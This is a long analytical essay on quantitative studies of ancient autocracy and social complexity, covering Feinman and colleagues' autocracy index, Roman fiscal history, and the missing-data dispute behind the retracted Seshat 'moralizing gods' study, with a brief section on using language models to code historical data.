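For each of the six questions, the researchers average the proxies for which they have evidence, which gives a score from 0 to 1. They add the six scores to get the autocracy index, which runs from 0 to 6. The first four questions measure the concentration of power, and the last two measure the exclusion of citizens.

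One proxy under the first question is the place where leaders met to decide. If it was a palace, the expert enters 1. A semi-restricted building, such as an administrative building or a temple, gets 0.5, and a council house gets 0. To see how much this matters, take an invented city with the following evidence for the whole first question:

| Proxy | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed central precinct | Yes | 1 |
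| Central palace | Yes | 1 |
| Size of the palace compared with an average house | 100 times | 0.5 |
| Palace more than five times the average house | Yes | 1 |
| Place where leaders made decisions | Administrative building | 0.5 |
| No meeting places in the countryside | No data | left out |

The five scores add up to 4, so the average is 0.8. If the leaders had met in the palace, the average would have been 0.9, and with a council house it would have been 0.7. The choice between a palace and a council house therefore changes this city's average by 0.2 on a scale of 6.

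In a Scientific American interview, *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Feinman says there are so many proxies that a quibble over one will not affect the overall results very much. That is true of isolated mistakes, but a single interpretation can determine several proxies at once. Suppose further digging shows that the invented city's "palace" was the council house, and that the largest real house was only three times the average. Four of the five scores would then be 0, and the average would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If the building stood on the main square, a proxy under the fourth question, whether the largest open space was next to the palace, would change too. Together, these changes could lower the index by nearly a full point.

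Many archaeologists used to think that only an autocrat could have made people build the giant pyramids of Teotihuacan, near Mexico City. Over roughly the past decade, excavators have tunnelled under the three largest pyramids and found offerings and sacrificial victims, but no king. Feinman now considers the city's government fairly collective. He points out that 10 or 12 people could meet on top of its pyramids, while the temples of the Maya city of Tikal have room for two or three at most.

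### What went together with autocracy

Feinman and colleagues then compared the index with one other variable at a time:

| Variable | R² with the autocracy index | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began in the region | 0.047 | 39 |
| Population (logarithmic) | 0.112 | 40 |
| Levels in the civic and ceremonial hierarchy | 0.166 | 35 |
| Inequality in graves and valuable goods | 0.367 | 40 |
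| Inequality in house sizes | 0.392 | 20 |
| External minus internal financing | 0.437 | 39 |
| Officials chosen for loyalty or kinship, not merit | 0.533 | 31 |
| External financing | 0.537 | 40 |
| Spectacular rather than participatory ritual | 0.585 | 39 |

Population accounts for about a ninth (0.112) of the variation in the index, according to the paper, though in the interview Feinman puts it at around a quarter for both this study and an earlier one on inequality. The index also did not differ consistently between Europe, Asia and the Americas. These results contradict an old and influential view in archaeology that farming led to large populations, which needed powerful rulers.

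Size could still limit how autocratic a polity can become. Human Bridges' *Scale Raises the Ceiling, but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy Prevails* (2026), an article based on the study, says that larger populations make extreme autocracy possible but not necessary. In that case, small polities would all be fairly collective, and large ones would range from collective to autocratic. Fitting a straight line to the data is a poor test of this because the line shows how the average changes with size but reveals little about the spread.

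As an indicator of autocracy, the source of funding has a lower R² than spectacular ritual and almost the same R² as the way rulers chose officials. Feinman and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the strongest indicator, and Human Bridges' *Vicious Cycles*, another article on the study, says that it was the strongest "by far". The researchers have a theoretical reason for singling out finance, since they regard it as a possible cause of autocracy and the other two mainly as things autocrats do. Co-author Jacob Holland-Lulewicz says in Penn State's *Q&A* that spectacle and the appointment of loyal officials are not necessarily drivers of autocracy. Finance is well ahead of the other possible causes that the team tested, but that ranking depends on the theory about which factors are causes as well as on the R² values.

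The ritual result also follows partly from how the measures are defined. Two of the three ritual proxies record whether the ruler was the central figure in public ritual and whether the ruler claimed to be a god. The autocracy index already includes the ruler's prominence in monuments, inscriptions and art, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising. External financing has a milder version of this problem, because one of its four proxies covers royal or princely estates, which a city without kings or princes cannot have.

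The study also gives less direct support to the theory's central claim, that needing taxes makes rulers share power, than to the claim that rulers with their own revenue don't share it. Polities with more external financing tended to be more autocratic. The researchers say the results for internal financing alone were less robust, because every government in the sample collected some taxes or labour.

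Still, the finance view can explain some differences that iron and cavalry can't. Turchin's IronCav variable is 0 for all of Mesoamerica before the Spanish came, yet the autocracy scores of its polities range from highly collective to highly autocratic. Feinman explains the contrast between Teotihuacan and the Classic Maya by their sources of revenue. Maya lords controlled the trade in cacao, jade, obsidian and feathers along the Usumacinta River, while Teotihuacan probably depended on labour taxes. Other differences in weaponry might also have mattered.

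### Conquest as a source of revenue

*Vicious Cycles* lists technological development among the things that were not strong predictors of autocracy, but the study does not support this. The team planned to collect some technological information as background, but they report no result for weapons, metals, horses or writing as a possible cause of autocracy. The closest factor they report on is the number of years since farming began. Their findings concern how the concentration of power in a polity relates to its size, and how it relates to capability remains untested.

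Military capability could also concentrate power through the mechanism the theory describes. Feinman and colleagues include war booty in their definition of external financing, although it is not one of the four proxies they scored (estates, slavery, mines and trade routes). Blanton and Fargher did count revenue from war and empire, if the ruler controlled it directly and it clearly exceeded the cost of the army. A better weapon could therefore lead to conquests that bring in enough money for the ruler to stop bargaining with taxpayers. On this account, the dominance and concentration hypotheses are both true, and revenue connects them.

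Rome is the best-known example. For more than two centuries, the Republic's largest source of public revenue was the *tributum*, a property levy that paid the infantry. Rome stopped collecting it from citizens in 167 BCE, when it could live on the profits of its empire. The historian James Tan, in *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History*, argues that this effectively disenfranchised the citizens. The state no longer needed their money, so they could not stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at its expense. Eventually, a few individuals had more resources than the public institutions that were supposed to restrain them. Julius Caesar, for example, became rich by conquering Gaul and used the wealth to challenge the Republic.

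Unlike in the theory's standard case, the Republic had no king to monopolize the booty. The money went to many competing aristocrats, and sole rule followed after more than a century of rivalry and civil war. So external revenue can help create an autocrat where there was none, but much depends on who receives it first. In the invented valley where every household owned its own horses, the assembly divided the tribute, and conquest gave no single family an independent income.

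The earlier period, when citizens paid the levy, was not especially egalitarian either. Wealthy landowners collected the *tributum* and passed it on to the soldiers of their district. Tan (2022) argues in *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* that politics was mostly calm in those years because this arrangement reinforced the social hierarchy. An elite that needs people's taxes may have to respect certain limits, but it can still stay in power.

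### How far forty cases can go

The same experts judged both how autocratic each place was and how it was financed. They knew the theory, and several had helped develop it. This may not matter much for a well-documented state, but Teotihuacan left no written records of its revenue, so an archaeologist has to infer both its politics and its finances from buildings and artefacts. Someone who already thinks of the city as collective may be inclined to conclude that it was funded by taxes. Even a slight bias of this kind, repeated across many cases, would inflate the correlation. Blanton and Fargher coded about 80 percent of their cases independently and then compared results, which catches careless errors but not shared assumptions.

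Feinman and colleagues also revised their proxies during the project. They designed the protocol at a workshop in 2023, tried it on 12 cases, found the results promising, and then added more people and cases. They call the process "reflexive and iterative". Revising a new measure is sensible, since some questions turn out to be impossible to answer for half the sites. But it also gives researchers many small chances to keep the versions that produce the expected pattern. Applying the final proxies, unchanged, to new cases would be a much stricter test.

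Each regression relates the index to only one other variable, so finance may appear to matter only because larger polities were both more autocratic and better supplied with mines and trade routes. The correlations nearly rule this out for population. External financing has a correlation of 0.73 with autocracy (the square root of 0.537), while population has a correlation of 0.33. Even if population and external financing had a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for population would lower the 0.73 only to about 0.69. Adjusting for a factor closely linked to both finance and autocracy could lower it more, and frequent conquest is an obvious candidate.

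The direction of cause is harder to establish. In the Scientific American interview, Feinman says that autocrats try to turn free farmers, whom they have to tax, into captive labourers on estates. In that case, autocracy produces external financing. The paper describes feedback loops between finance, power and inequality. Most places in the sample appear only once, so the data cannot show which came first. Rome, with its seven periods, could help, but a sequence from one city has the usual problems of a case history.

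These seven periods also make the sample look larger than it is. Rome in one period resembles Rome in the next, so 40 observations contain less information than 40 unrelated polities would. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects a correlation that really exists, shows how much this matters. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. By a standard approximation, the smallest correlation *r* that *n* independent cases detect with that probability satisfies

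½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)] = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(*n* − 3)

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. With 40 cases, the right-hand side is 2.80 / 6.08 = 0.46, so *r* has to be at least about 0.43, or an R² of about 0.185. If each place counts only once, *n* is 31 and *r* has to be nearly 0.49, or an R² of about 0.235. The threshold would be higher still if neighbouring polities copied from each other.

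The correlation for external financing is far above either threshold, so bias in the coding, which could have inflated it, is a bigger worry than the small sample. The small sample matters more for the findings that a factor has little effect. With 40 independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² runs from almost 0 to about 0.34 for population, and its upper end is about 0.25 for the time since farming began. Even an R² of 0.34 leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained, so the study gives good reason to reject the idea that population size makes autocracy inevitable, but much less reason to think that size hardly matters.

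The same limit would apply to weapons. Suppose someone added a score for military technology to the dataset, and its true R² with the autocracy index was 0.10, about the same as for population. With 40 independent cases, we would find a significant correlation only about half the time, so we could learn very little from a negative result.

Feinman and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say that more cases could modify their findings to some extent, but they strongly suspect that the main conclusions will hold. They plan to add cases, which they need because all 40 observations come from the Americas, Asia and Europe. They say that two of them reviewed all the preliminary coding for consistency and that the whole group discussed the results at a second workshop. They add that their findings agree with those of Blanton and Fargher, whose sample includes ten African states. This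 agreement gives the findings some support, but the two teams share a theory and some of their members have worked together, for example on *The Fiscal Economy of Good Government* (2021). More usefully, Feinman and colleagues (2025) have published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a single observation for Rome.

Data on Mesopotamia address two of the gaps, the lack of a time dimension and the absence of war. *The Origins of Political Institutions* follows 44 Mesopotamian polities at half-century intervals from 3050 to 1750 BCE. When farming conditions were poor, elites gave other people stronger political and property rights to convince them that they would share in the returns from joint investments. In an earlier version of the study, *The Rise of Inclusive Political Institutions*, the estimates stay very similar after adjusting for the severity of external and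 internal conflicts, so differences in the severity of war do not explain the result. The evidence comes from one region and concerns the difficulty of farming rather than the source of revenue, but it supports the same basic idea that elites share power with people whose cooperation they need.

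## The case that coded history is too unreliable to decide

Turchin's equations and the autocracy index both rely on data that people have coded, and for many early societies the evidence behind that data is thin. Sceptics argue that the way researchers handle the gaps can decide a study's result before they test any theory. Their best example concerns religion, but it involves the Seshat database, several of the same researchers and the same century-by-century records as the work on weapons.

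### Moralizing gods and the first million people

According to the "big gods" hypothesis, large societies became possible because people believed in gods who punish those who wrong others. Strangers who fear the same god have some reason to trust each other. If this is right, societies should have grown faster once such beliefs appeared.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested the prediction on 414 polities from 30 areas in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They counted a god as moralizing if it ruled or created the cosmos and enforced human morality. They also counted any supernatural force, such as karma, that punished unfairness, failure to return favours or disloyalty to the group. They combined 51 variables on each society's size and organization into a social complexity score from 0 to 1.

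Twelve areas had complexity scores from before and after the first evidence of moralizing gods. On average, complexity grew more than five times faster before that date than after it. In ten of the twelve, the gods appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods did not help build large societies, though they may have helped hold them together.

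Beliefs leave little trace until somebody writes them down, so moralizing gods might have gone unrecorded in smaller societies. The researchers considered this and pointed out that in nine of the twelve areas, writing came before the first evidence of such gods, by 400 years on average. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people who could write would soon have written about what their gods punished. Early scribes often had other work, such as keeping accounts.

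### How "unknown" became "absent"

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues examined the researchers' published data and computer code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021). They found that 490 of the 801 observations of religious belief in the analysis, or 61 percent, had no known value. Seshat's coders had marked them "unknown" or "suspected unknown", and most came from societies of fewer than a million people. The researchers' code changed all of them to zero, which meant that moralizing gods were absent. The researchers' article did not mention this step.

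In eleven of the twelve areas, the data contained only unknowns, and no recorded absences, before moralizing gods first appeared. The twelfth, the Middle Yellow River Valley, had a single recorded absence. Across the whole dataset, Beheim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between values that were missing and values that were counted as absent, so only about a dozen of the 311 known values can have been "absent". The contrast between small societies without moralizing gods and large societies with them therefore came almost entirely from recoding missing values as absent.

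Ten invented societies are enough to reproduce the effect. Six of them have no evidence about moralizing gods, and all six are small:

| Society | Population | Evidence | Unknown counted as absent | Known cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
| B | 5,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
| C | 10,000 | Present | 1 | 1 |
| D | 20,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
| E | 50,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
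| F | 100,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
| G | 300,000 | Unknown | 0 | left out |
| H | 2 million | Present | 1 | 1 |
| I | 5 million | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| J | 20 million | Present | 1 | 1 |

If "unknown" counts as "absent", one of the seven small societies has moralizing gods (14 percent), compared with two of the three large ones (67 percent), so these gods seem more common in large societies. Counting only the known cases reverses the pattern, because the one remaining small society has moralizing gods (100 percent), while the large societies stay at 67 percent.

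Beheim and colleagues analysed the known cases alone and also tried two standard ways of filling in missing values. One draws each missing value at random from the known ones. In the invented table, three of the four known values are "present", so this method assigns moralizing gods to an average of 4.5 of the six unknown societies and raises the share among small societies to 79 percent. The other treats "present" and "absent" as equally likely, which gives 57 percent for the small societies and nearly removes the difference without reversing it. In the real data, moralizing gods were likely under all three methods at levels of complexity far below the supposed threshold of a million people.

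The table also shows a weakness in the reanalysis, because the 100 percent for small societies comes from society C alone. In the real data nearly every known value was "present", so an analysis of the known values was bound to find moralizing gods almost everywhere. The reanalysis also assumes that societies without records had much the same beliefs as societies with them. It is strong evidence that the data could not support the 2019 conclusion, but much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion.

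### Dates that are off by a century

The 2019 study also made a claim about what came first, and that claim depends on dates. In the supplement to their critique, Beheim and colleagues list what has to happen before a belief gets into the database. People have to hold it, and someone has to write it down in enough detail. The text has to survive, modern scholars have to find and understand it, and Seshat's researchers have to find what the scholars wrote. A failure at any step makes the belief look younger than it is, but monuments and coins can show a society's size and organization without any texts. Even if a religion and a state had developed at the same time, the state would tend to appear first in the data.

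Archaeologists know Hawaii's population history well, for example, but the 2019 data put the appearance of moralizing gods there at the arrival of Europeans, who could record such beliefs in writing.

To test how much the dates mattered, the critics moved the first appearance of the gods in each of the twelve areas one century earlier, the smallest step in the data. This reversed the result, and complexity now grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. Such a small shift could do this because Seshat follows places, and a place's entry describes whichever polity controls it. In the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain, an empire with a well-documented religion took over an area of small polities, and the recorded population rose from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century. Moving the dates meant that this jump counted as growth after the gods appeared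 instead of before.

Patrick Savage, one of the lead researchers on the 2019 study, replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* within days of the critics' first draft. He objected that moralizing gods are known to have reached some areas by conquest or diffusion from societies that were already complex. Moving the date back makes little sense where historians know who brought the religion and when.

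This is a fair point about six of the twelve areas, where conquerors or missionaries brought the first documented moralizing gods. But when the critics tested only the other six, complexity no longer grew at a significantly different rate before and after the gods. Six areas are too few to rule out a real difference or to support a claim about world history. The critics' models also put the likely origin of the beliefs 600 to 1,400 years before the first record of them.

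### The retraction and the "retake"

The researchers retracted the article in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, they accepted that they should have labelled many early entries "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of converting unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They also said that revised data still strongly supported their conclusions. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing. His group's critique was accepted nearly two years after submission.

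The following year, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) published a corrected version, which they called a "retake", in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They used an expanded database and a more direct statistical test of causes, and again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods, and that the gods did not contribute to those increases. Turchin wrote in a blog post that year, *Big Gods and Big Societies*, that the controversy was finally coming to a close.

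Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) argued in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* that every step from producing the data to reporting the results made it impossible to test the hypothesis. They were criticizing a companion article in the same journal issue, in which the Seshat team traced both social complexity and moralizing religion to war and productive farming. The critics objected that most of the missing values had now become "inferred absent" without any basis in the historical record.

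In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) replied that their critics had apparently not read the 210 pages of narrative and 219 pages of tables that justified the codes. A review board had made each decision after consulting a specialist. Where the evidence was too poor, as for the Mande people of the inland Niger delta, the code remained "unknown".

For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, the board inferred that interpersonal morality was not the main concern of religion, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. For the same place and period, it inferred that people expected the gods to punish individual wrongdoers. Oaths in many Indo-European languages have similar formulas, which suggests a very old belief that the gods punished oath-breakers.

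These are informed judgements, and much better than coding every gap as a zero. But the first extends a general view about early religions back over three thousand years, and that view is close to what the study was supposed to test. If experts believe that moralizing religion came late and fill in the early centuries accordingly, the data will tend to show that it did.

The revised codes also contain substantial concessions. They record at least some supernatural punishment of moral wrongs in Hawaii from 1000 CE, long before Europeans arrived, and in Latium, the region around Rome, from as early as 3600 BCE, where the 2019 article had cited evidence from about 500 BCE. The companion article reserves the term "moralizing religion" for cases where morality between people is the main concern. This definition is defensible but demanding, and a more demanding definition will usually give a later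 date. The disagreement is partly about which beliefs count. Purzycki (2025), in *Morality and the Gods*, maintains that religion and morality are linked in most parts of the world, in very different forms.

Six of the critics in *Nature* worked on a competing project, the Database of Religious History, so professional rivalry may have sharpened the dispute. But their count of the missing values doesn't depend on that rivalry, and anyone can repeat it.

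### What gaps do to weapons and to power

Weapons are easier to trace than beliefs when there are no written records, because iron, stone walls and horse bones can last for thousands of years. Wooden bows, slings and leather armour usually rot, but metal arrowheads and sling bullets may survive.

Even so, Seshat scores a weapon as zero when there is no evidence of its use, which resembles the 2019 mistake. If archaeologists have excavated one region thoroughly and another hardly at all, the second will appear to have had fewer weapons and probably fewer officials, so the two scores will be correlated even if weapons had no effect on government. IronCav, the strongest predictor in the 2022 study of 17 theories, is less exposed to this problem because it comes from regional maps and doesn't depend on what survived in each polity.

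The 2022 study dealt with missing entries by multiple imputation. A computer estimated each missing value from what is known about the same society and similar ones, then added some random variation. The researchers repeated this 20 times and ran the analysis on every completed copy of the data. If the results differ widely between copies, the missing data matter. Putting a zero in every gap would hide this uncertainty by treating unknown values as known.

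The method still assumes that societies with gaps resemble societies without them once the known variables are taken into account. This is doubtful for government institutions, because professional judges and legal codes are hard to detect without texts, so the known values come mostly from societies that wrote. Using those values to fill the gaps for societies without writing may credit them with too many judges. Making twenty filled-in copies of the data would not reveal the error, because every copy would contain it.

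Dates raise a similar problem because archaeologists can find iron and horses in the ground, while many features of government appear only in documents. This would tend to make government look younger than it was, so weapons would seem to come first even where the two developed together. In the religion data, shifting the dates by one century reversed the result. A similar test of the 2022 study would date the first judges and bureaucrats one, two and three centuries earlier and check whether iron and cavalry still predict them. The result for polity size is safer because settlements leave remains whether or not their inhabitants could write.

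Feinman and colleagues face the hardest version of the problem in their 2026 study of autocracy, because they want to know who made the decisions. They record "no data" separately from "not present" and leave the gaps out of their averages, which avoids the 2019 mistake but leaves a smaller sample for some comparisons, such as the one with inequality in house sizes.

Leaving gaps out of an average can also bias it. In an invented example, excavators find a city's closed central precinct and large palace, which each score 1, but no evidence of where its leaders met. The average is 1. If the leaders met in a council house, which scores 0, the true average would be 0.67. Errors like this would not cancel out if palaces are easier to find than the places where people shared power. An assembly that met in a field leaves nothing to excavate, and neither does a custom that lets elders overrule a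 king.

The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against claims about who ruled within states than against the claim that iron and cavalry came before larger states. The concentration hypothesis depends most on variables that describe who ruled, and for these the least evidence survives.

### Historians' objections

Many historians would doubt such databases even if every entry were complete, partly because of who does the coding. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues criticized Seshat's methods, including its use of research assistants. An assistant who reads a few secondary works on an unfamiliar society may choose an outdated book or miss a debate among specialists. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues defended the quality of their data in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. Experts do check the assistants' entries, but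 they can correct only what they examine closely, and a team that included several specialists in ancient religion and history missed the problem with the unknowns in the 2019 study.

Another objection is that whoever selects the sources can influence the result. Turchin and colleagues answer that this is a bigger problem in ordinary historical writing. An author who argues from examples can pick the ones that fit, and readers cannot weigh them against the rest. A database at least commits researchers to a fixed list of societies. The history of the 2019 article gives this reply some support, because critics could use the public data and code to trace the error to the lines that caused it. A historian who made the same assumption in a narrative might never have had to state it.

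The complaint that coding removes the context that gives a fact its meaning is harder to answer. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review published in November 2026, describes several versions of it. The historian Hekster argues that coincidence limits any search for regularities. Lempert doubts that researchers can measure the main variables consistently enough. The Egyptologist John Baines, who co-wrote the retracted article and so saw the process first-hand, warns that comparison can obscure as much as it reveals when it leaves out local circumstances. Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, deny that their methods reduce religion or social complexity in the way their critics suppose.

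How much the loss of context matters depends on the question. A historian of the Han army would learn little from a database entry that records only that the army had crossbows, though the same entry may be good enough for estimating when crossbows spread across Eurasia. But whether a council could refuse a king often depended on custom, personalities and who controlled the guards that year, and coding the council as "present" would hide all of that.

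Few historians take part in this work, so specialists seldom test the codes. Scheidel describes the neglect as mutual. He looked up the 20 most recent citations of Turchin's 2003 book *Historical Dynamics* and found that one came from a paper on Byzantine history and the rest from the social and natural sciences. As an editor of an ancient history journal, he once commissioned a survey to introduce his colleagues to this kind of research. At least nine of the survey's 16 citations came from its own authors, Turchin and his collaborators, or the field's own journal.

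Scheidel blames both sides. Historians often tell him that this is not how they do things any more, and he thinks they lose a framework for their own detailed studies. Turchin and his associates publish popular books and technical papers in science journals, but make little effort to reach historians.

The field has become concentrated. Of the 127 works in the review, 38 (29.9 percent) engage with Seshat and 44 (34.6 percent) have Turchin as an author or co-author. Of the 38 that engage with Seshat, 16 use its data or design tests around them, 14 are about the databank or its tools, and only eight discuss or criticize it. Studies that reach similar conclusions from one database are weaker evidence than the same number of studies with separate data, because an error in the database can affect all of them. An independent team that coded the same societies without seeing Seshat's entries would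 provide a much better check.

### Could language models do the coding?

Until recently, recoding hundreds of societies would have taken years of expert time. Scheidel hopes AI will make larger projects possible and let historians without statistical training join in.

HiST-LLM, a benchmark that Hauser and colleagues built from Seshat in 2024, was an early test of how accurately language models answer questions about history. It covers about 600 societies and 36,000 data points. Models had to classify features as present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. The best of the seven models tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. That was far too low for research, but today's models are much more capable, so the score is mainly useful as a record of how earlier models performed.

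Later work has tried a different task, recognizing the phases of political crises in historical texts. The review lists three works by Celli and colleagues, who trained and compared classifiers, and later large language models, on this task. The review itself made limited use of AI to propose whether to include some of the newer records. Both authors checked each proposal and made the final decisions.

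A high score on Seshat's published entries would not prove that a current model can code history reliably. The entries are online, so the model's training data may have included the answers. Scoring against them would also count the experts' mistakes as correct. A more useful test would use specialists' unpublished coding and include "unknown" among the possible answers. The 2019 study treated silence in the sources as evidence of absence, and a model that confidently did the same would repeat the error on a larger scale.

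Even a perfect reader could not recover a belief or political custom that left no trace. But a reliable model could make disagreements easier to examine. Researchers could have it code the same 400 societies several times, with different source lists and different rules for deciding when a trait was absent, and see which findings hold every time.

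## Whether social complexity means concentrated power

A historical database can test whether gains in capability concentrate power only if it records how concentrated power was. In the 2022 study of 17 theories, iron and cavalry predicted growth in three outcomes: Scale, Hier and Gov. Turchin and colleagues present these as dimensions of social complexity and don't conclude that new weapons put kings in charge. The scores don't record who made the decisions or who could stop them, so they can't show whether a large state with many layers of officials was controlled by a few people.

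### What the three scores count

Scale measures only size. Hier counts levels of hierarchy, including the lowest, so a society without ranks scores 1, but it doesn't record who appoints the people at each level. Gov gives equal weight to 11 features:

- professional officers, soldiers and priests
- full-time bureaucrats
- specialized government buildings
- an examination system and promotion by merit
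- a formal legal code, full-time judges, professional lawyers and courts

Two states can have identical scores for Scale, Hier and Gov even if power is much more concentrated in one than in the other. For example, two hypothetical states could each have a million people, the same army ranks and the same courts. In one, a king appoints every general and judge and dismisses them when he likes. In the other, 300 councillors, elected every year, make the appointments.

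Some features in Gov, such as professional soldiers, can give a ruler more power, while others may restrain the ruler. For example, a written legal code can limit what officials may do to people, and independent judges can enforce it, though a king can write a code that binds everyone except himself. Because Gov adds up features that can have opposite effects on power, its total is a poor measure of how concentrated power is.

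Members of the Seshat team have treated two of these features as signs of restraint. Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018), including Turchin, tested the idea that several Eurasian civilizations turned to universal moral principles and limits on rulers between about 800 and 200 BCE, in *A systematic assessment of 'Axial Age' proposals using global comparative historical evidence*. The 12 traits they looked for included a formal legal code and full-time bureaucrats, both of which also raise Gov. They took these two traits as signs that rules had begun to replace the ruler's whim.

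Turchin and colleagues had a practical reason for choosing these measures. They considered the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state, which requires a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence and is closer to the question of power. They rejected it partly because researchers usually can't determine whether a ruler in a society without writing claimed such a monopoly. That is sensible for a study covering 10,000 years, but it means the scores measure what researchers could find evidence for.

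### Where Gov and the autocracy index conflict

Promotion by merit raises Gov, which runs from 0 to 1, by one eleventh (0.09). Coders may mark it "present" only if the state had full-time bureaucrats and a formal merit system. Yet in the 2026 autocracy study by Feinman and colleagues, merit-based office was associated with less autocracy (R² = 0.533, a correlation of about −0.73). Their measure covers whether officials earned their positions, whether their duties were clear, and whether they served under rules or at the ruler's whim. They argue that a government funded by taxes needs competent people to collect them, while a ruler funded by a mine mostly needs loyal people to guard it.

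The correlation allows for exceptions. Seshat's *Merit Promotion* lists the practice as "present" in the Eastern Han Empire from 25 to 150 CE, the Samanid Empire in Central Asia from 819 to 942, and the Spanish Empire from 1716 to 1814. All three were hereditary monarchies. An emperor may promote by merit to free himself from powerful families, since officials from lesser families depend more on him. Merit promotion is therefore compatible with concentrated power but is not evidence of it.

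Government buildings create a more direct conflict because they affect the autocracy index itself. Gov gives a point for specialized government buildings, which must be separate from the ruler's palace. If a state that had always been run from the palace built offices and moved its decision-making there, Gov would rise, but the autocracy index would fall because it scores a palace higher.

### Rome, scored twice

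The two schemes can be compared on Rome, where the loss of shared power is well documented. Feinman and colleagues place the Republic among their relatively democratic cases. They write that under the emperors, appointed aristocrats loyal to the ruler replaced elected officeholders, and the imperial household took over public buildings.

The table compares the Republic around 150 BCE with the Principate, the first three centuries of rule by emperors. Seshat's *Examination System* supplies the code for examinations under the Principate, and Mullins and colleagues date Rome's first professional bureaucracy to the very end of the imperial period. The other entries come from applying the published rules to well-known facts about Rome, not from the teams' own coding.

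| Scheme | Feature | Republic | Principate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gov | Formal legal code | 1 | 1 |
| Gov | Full-time bureaucrats | 0 | 0 |
| Gov | Merit promotion (requires full-time bureaucrats) | 0 | 0 |
| Gov | Examination system | 0 | 0 |
| Gov | Professional soldiers | 0 | 1 |
| Autocracy index | Leaders decide in a palace | 0 | 1 |
| Autocracy index | Power passes down within a family | 0 | 1 |
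| Autocracy index | Public inscriptions focus on a ruling dynasty | 0 | 1 |

On these features, Gov rises by 0.09. The autocracy index rises by about 0.7 on its scale of 6, because the three proxies belong to questions with six, five and three proxies (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/3). Both totals rise even though they measure different things. Gov rises because soldiering became a profession. It would have risen just as much if the Senate had kept command of the army, and the end of competitive elections has no effect on it.

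Scale, by contrast, rose mostly before one-man rule began. Rome conquered most of its empire while it still elected its leaders, growing from a few million people to tens of millions, which adds about one point on a logarithmic scale. Even if the population had grown by half under one-man rule, Scale would have risen by less than 0.2. Conquest may still have led to one-man rule by enriching a few commanders, as the finance theory suggests, but Scale can't show when power changed hands.

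### The iron law of oligarchy

A good reply is that complexity may indirectly measure power. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early 20th century that a few leaders end up running every organization, even a democratic one. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. In the version that Turchin and colleagues tested, each extra level of command gives more power to the people at the top, who then build state institutions to protect their position. If that is right, Hier would be a rough measure of concentrated power.

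The study found that Hier did not help predict later growth in Scale or Gov. This counts against the whole sequence of causes but not against its first step, because the study had no measure of power. Longer chains of command might have made rulers more powerful without leading them to build larger or more specialized states.

Feinman and colleagues come closer to testing the first step. Across 35 observations, states with more levels in their civic and ceremonial hierarchy tended to score higher on the autocracy index. The correlation was 0.41, so the number of levels accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the index (R² = 0.166). Even if we treat the observations as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.01 to 0.42, so the true relationship could be negligible or fairly strong. The researchers conclude that the iron law may often apply but is not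 inescapable.

Long chains of command could weaken the relationship because they also make it harder for a ruler to control people. Suppose officials at each level carry out 90 percent of what their superiors order. Officials two levels below the ruler would then carry out 81 percent of the ruler's orders, and officials six levels below would carry out about 53 percent. Turchin's own theory includes provincial rulers who keep the taxes and secede. A count of levels does not measure how well officials and provinces obey the ruler.

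### One dimension for 536 societies

In his review of Turchin's 2025 book, Scheidel highlights the finding that a single dimension captures 79 percent of the variation in measures of complexity across 536 polities. If so many features of societies rise and fall together, the concentration of power might rise and fall with them.

The 79 percent comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the variables that accounts for the most variation in them. This sum, called the first component, describes only the variables included in the analysis. If nine measures of complexity are each scaled to contribute one unit of variation, a first component that captures 79 percent accounts for 7.11 of the nine units. If a tenth measure, the ruler's power, were added and were completely unrelated to the other nine, the first component would still account for 7.11 units, now out of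 ten, or 71 percent. A single dimension would still seem to summarize these societies very well, although it would contain no information about the ruler's power.

Turchin and colleagues found that levels in the army, the administration and the settlement pattern were closely correlated, but levels in the religious hierarchy were much less closely related to them. They concluded that religious levels reflect a different characteristic and left them out of Hier. This made Hier more coherent, but an independent priesthood is one of the institutions that could restrain a king. The autocracy index accounts for this by scoring a polity as less autocratic if its religious and political hierarchies were partly separate.

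In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) applied a clustering method to 271 societies from an improved version of Seshat's data and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters. Types based on complexity have the same limitation as a single dimension, because societies of the same type may still differ in who rules them.

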